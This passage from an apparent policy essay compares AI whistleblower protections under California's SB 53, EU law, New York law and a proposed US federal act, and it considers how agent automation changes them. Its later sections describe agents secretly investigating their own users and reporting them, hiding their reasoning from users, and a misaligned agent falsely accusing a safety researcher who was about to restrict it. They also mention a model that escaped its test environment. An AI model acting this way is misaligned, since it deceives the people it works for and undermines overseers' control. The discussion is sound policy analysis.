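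| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for certain AI risks | Danger from a "catastrophic risk", or a breach of the state's rules for frontier AI | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues |
| California's general law | All employees | Breaches of any law | Government agencies, managers, some colleagues |
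| New York's general law | Employees, former employees, contractors | Breaches of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Usually a supervisor first, then public bodies |
| EU Whistleblowing Directive | Nearly anyone who learned of the problem through work | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | The company, the authorities and sometimes the public |
| Proposed US federal Act | Current and former AI employees | Breaches of law, security weaknesses, or a substantial and specific danger | Government or the employer |

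California's SB 53 lets some employees report a danger even when no law has been broken. But the danger must come from a catastrophic risk, which *Labor Code section 1107* (Public.Law) defines narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1bn of damage. It must also involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escapes its developer's or user's control, or carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

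A researcher who foresaw the break-in at Hugging Face might have struggled to meet this standard. The model escaped its test environment, but she would also have needed reasonable cause to believe that it could do damage on that scale. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* warns that the high threshold may discourage people from reporting, because nobody can precisely calculate the harm from a new kind of risk.

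Employees who do qualify get useful help. The statute, as published on FindLaw, requires large developers to let them report anonymously inside the company, update them monthly on the investigation, and show the reports to directors at least quarterly. If an employee sues and shows that her report contributed to her punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have punished her even without the report. A rule like this could matter a great deal in a dispute like the one over OpenAI's safety executive.

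According to LawAI, the state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliation, about what Anthropic spends on an average employee in three days, though a court could also award damages. SB 53 doesn't protect people who go to the press. It also leaves out contractors, whom legislators removed from the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that such late amendments weakened safeguards that critics had sought.

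SB 53 doesn't protect outside evaluators either. METR's staff at Anthropic may see as much as many employees do, but they would have no claim under the law if Anthropic ended the arrangement because they had gone to the attorney general.

It is also unclear what the attorney general could do with a report. LawAI notes that the office has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, so a researcher could meet every requirement for protection and still find that nobody had the power to stop the project.

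The EU's AI Office opened a confidential reporting tool in late 2025, but the law didn't automatically protect people who reported AI Act breaches from retaliation until 2 August 2026, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. On the same day, the office gained formal powers to investigate and enforce the rules for general-purpose models (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). It still prefers to start by talking informally with a company.

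According to Koivula and Koch's guide for potential whistleblowers, the EU rules cover contractors, job applicants and former workers, and anyone can go to the authorities without trying the company first. People can also go public if the authorities fail to respond properly, or if they reasonably believe that the danger is imminent. But national governments have implemented the directive differently, and some may take longer to add the AI Act.

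The protection has two gaps that matter for the automation of AI research. It applies only to working relationships under EU law, so it does little for a researcher in San Francisco with a Californian contract. Using agents to do a lab's research is an internal use of a model, and Koivula and Koch also say it is unclear whether the protection covers risks that arise only from a company's internal use.

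The original version of New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, had a section protecting AI whistleblowers. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amended version, signed in March, removes that section. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

New York's general whistleblower law still applies, and in some ways it is better than California's special one. The New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition* covers contractors and former employees, has no threshold of 50 victims, and also protects someone who refuses to take part in a dangerous practice. A researcher would have a claim in New York if her employer fired her for refusing to run a training method that she reasonably believed posed a substantial and specific danger. She would normally have to raise the matter with a supervisor before going to a public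 body, unless the danger was imminent or she expected a cover-up.

**Federal law.** Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would extend a similar standard to AI employees nationwide and cancel any contract that waived these rights. It would entitle wrongly dismissed workers to reinstatement and double back pay. The Senate referred the bill to a committee on 15 May 2025 and had taken no further action by June 2026, according to Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical rules that would also cover contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to improve and pass the protections in late August.

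LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that federal law protects people from lawsuits and prosecution for confidentially giving a trade secret to the government, but only if their sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Someone who reports a lawful but dangerous training run doesn't get this immunity, and almost any useful evidence about a training run is likely to be a trade secret.

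### When an agent has the protected role

SB 53 protects someone who reports a catastrophic risk only if they are a "covered employee", which it defines as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include deaths caused by a model that is out of control and some cases where a model deceives its developer to avoid monitoring. LawAI thinks the definition could be read to cover everyone who works on information security or only a few members of the safety team, and that a court may have to decide.

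Automation makes it harder to settle which employees the law protects. Suppose 40 people at a lab test models for dangerous abilities. Agents take over the testing, 36 people move to product work, and four stay to approve the agents' reports. One of the 36 later comes across a test result that frightens her. On a narrow reading of the law, she is no longer responsible for that risk, so California protects her only if she can point to a breach of law. The four who stayed have full protection, but they may have read only the agents' summaries.

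The anonymous channel would also offer less anonymity. If only four people were entitled to use it, rather than 40, the company could probably guess who had made a report. According to LawAI, SB 53 does not explicitly forbid the company from trying to identify that person.

A court could be more generous and hold that anyone who supervises, maintains or relies on the testing agents is partly responsible for the risk. California's general whistleblower law would also help, since it lets any employee report a breach of SB 53, including a false public statement by a large developer about how it manages catastrophic risks. If a lab publicly promised that people would read every serious test result and then had agents read them instead, any employee could report it.

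Agents could also replace the people who receive reports. SB 53 protects an employee who reports to a manager or to another covered employee with authority to investigate. If a lab let an agent collect and investigate complaints, a report made only to the agent might not be protected, because the agent is neither a manager nor a covered employee. Nobody seems to have tested this in court.

New York's law avoids most of these problems by protecting employees "whether or not within the scope of the employee's job duties". Protection depends on whether the employee reasonably believes that something is dangerous. Other legislatures could easily copy this wording, and it would keep working however labs divided the job between people and agents. But it wouldn't help employees who no longer saw the test results.

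### Should agents report wrongdoing?

If AI agents see what people used to see, they could also report it. The online essay *AIs as Whistleblowers* proposes that labs give their internal agents whistleblowing channels and train the agents to use them. In its example, an agent working to speed up a training pipeline finds that an outside account can open unreleased models. The agent traces this access to the person it is working for, who has also switched off the security alerts. Asking him about this would warn a thief, so the agent sends the evidence to the company's whistleblowing office instead.

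The case for this is fairly strong on the first and fifth conditions. Agents can read code, logs and Slack messages that no employee has time to read, and they have no salary or shares to lose. Anyone at a lab who plans to steal a model or falsify a safety report will increasingly need agents to do part of the work, so agents are likely to see some of the wrongdoing.

False reports are the most obvious danger. Suppose a lab's agents carry out a million tasks a month, ten of which involve misconduct. The agents report nine of these and wrongly report one innocent task in a thousand. The whistleblowing office then gets about 1,000 false reports and nine true ones, so fewer than 1% are true. For half the reports to be true, the agents could wrongly report only about one innocent task in 110,000.

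Agents could make fewer mistakes by investigating before reporting. In another of the essay's examples, an agent notices that somebody has removed three cases from a safety test. It checks the records, finds that two senior engineers approved the change and that better tests replaced the old ones, and reports nothing. But an agent that investigates its user in secret needs somewhere to keep notes and perhaps a way to hide its reasoning from that user. *AIs as Whistleblowers* acknowledges that an agent with bad aims could use the same secrecy to scheme, and suggests that monitors should always be able to read the notes and any hidden reasoning.

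People and agents could also abuse the system. An employee could plant false evidence in a file so that an agent reports a rival. A misaligned agent could accuse a safety researcher who was about to restrict it. Staff might also stop discussing problems in writing if they know that the agents they work with may report them, which would leave the agents and everyone else with less information about those problems.

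Ten thousand copies of one model share its blind spots, so they aren't independent witnesses, and n in the formula is closer to one than to 10,000. Whoever controls the training can also lower p for every copy at once. SB 53's ban on company policies that prevent disclosure protects employees but doesn't cover software.

Labs' published policies don't yet give agents the job of reporting other people's wrongdoing. Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 4.7, quoted in *AIs as Whistleblowers*, says that the model sometimes reported wrongdoing in tests, but only when working inside an organisation that was deliberately hiding serious harm. Anthropic called this "unintended behavior" and advised customers not to give such models both powerful tools and information that could look like evidence of grave misconduct. OpenAI does ask its models, in its published rules, to tell users about side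 effects such as deleted files, but this covers only the effects of the models' own actions.

The labs' policies for human whistleblowers are also limited. OpenAI published one in October 2024, after a row over the terms it set for departing employees. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticises it for offering few specific guarantees and for sending reports through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. Anthropic was preparing to publish its policy in December 2025. Neither Meta nor Google's parent company, Alphabet, answered when Transformer asked whether they would do the same.

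An internal channel for AI agents is worth trying, since the company can check each report before anyone suffers for it. Labs could measure the agents' accuracy by planting fake misconduct and seeing what they report. External reporting is much riskier while nobody knows the error rate, because one false alarm could reveal trade secrets or start an official investigation. But if the chief executive is the wrongdoer, an internal report may end up with him. An agent could instead report to the board or to embedded evaluators, who are outside his direct control but already have permission to see confidential material.

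### Could activity logs replace witnesses?

Agents leave a much fuller record than people do. If a manager told an agent to delete the worst result from a safety report, the agent's log could contain the exact instruction, the time and both versions of the report. A human researcher given the same order might remember it differently a year later, or deny it. Automation could therefore improve the third condition, evidence.

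But someone has to read the log and report what it shows, and all the possible readers have limitations. Managers may have given the order themselves. The lab's monitoring team and its AI monitors can search everything, but the same managers oversee both. Embedded evaluators are more independent, but they see only what their agreements allow, and California's SB 53 doesn't protect them. In September the state created separate systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors, according to Lau and colleagues. Certification may help the public judge which evaluators are competent, but evaluators also need access to the log.

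The EU's AI Office can now open a formal investigation, but it would need some reason to suspect a particular project among the millions of tasks that agents perform. An employee who is present when something goes wrong can report it without being asked. An order might also never appear in a log. If executives agree over dinner to ignore a test result, the agents would record only that the release went ahead.

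The company controls the log, so it can delete entries, restrict access or stop recording. Logs of agents' work can also easily become a record of what staff do. OpenAI used its internal messages and documents to look for leakers. A lab that stored every exchange between its researchers and their agents could check who had opened a file that was later leaked to a newspaper. More complete records could therefore make people less likely to speak out, at a time when fewer of them have anything to report.

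Labs could reduce both problems by keeping logs that nobody can alter without leaving a trace, and by storing an encrypted copy with an outside body. The company would keep the key for ordinary purposes, and an evaluator, regulator or court could open particular entries under agreed rules. The company would have to be denied access to the list of who had viewed each entry, because that list would identify the source.

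A witness would then need far less courage and evidence. She wouldn't have to copy a confidential document or persuade a second colleague to confirm her story. She could tell an evaluator that a model's safety report had changed on the night of 3 March, and the evaluator could check the log.
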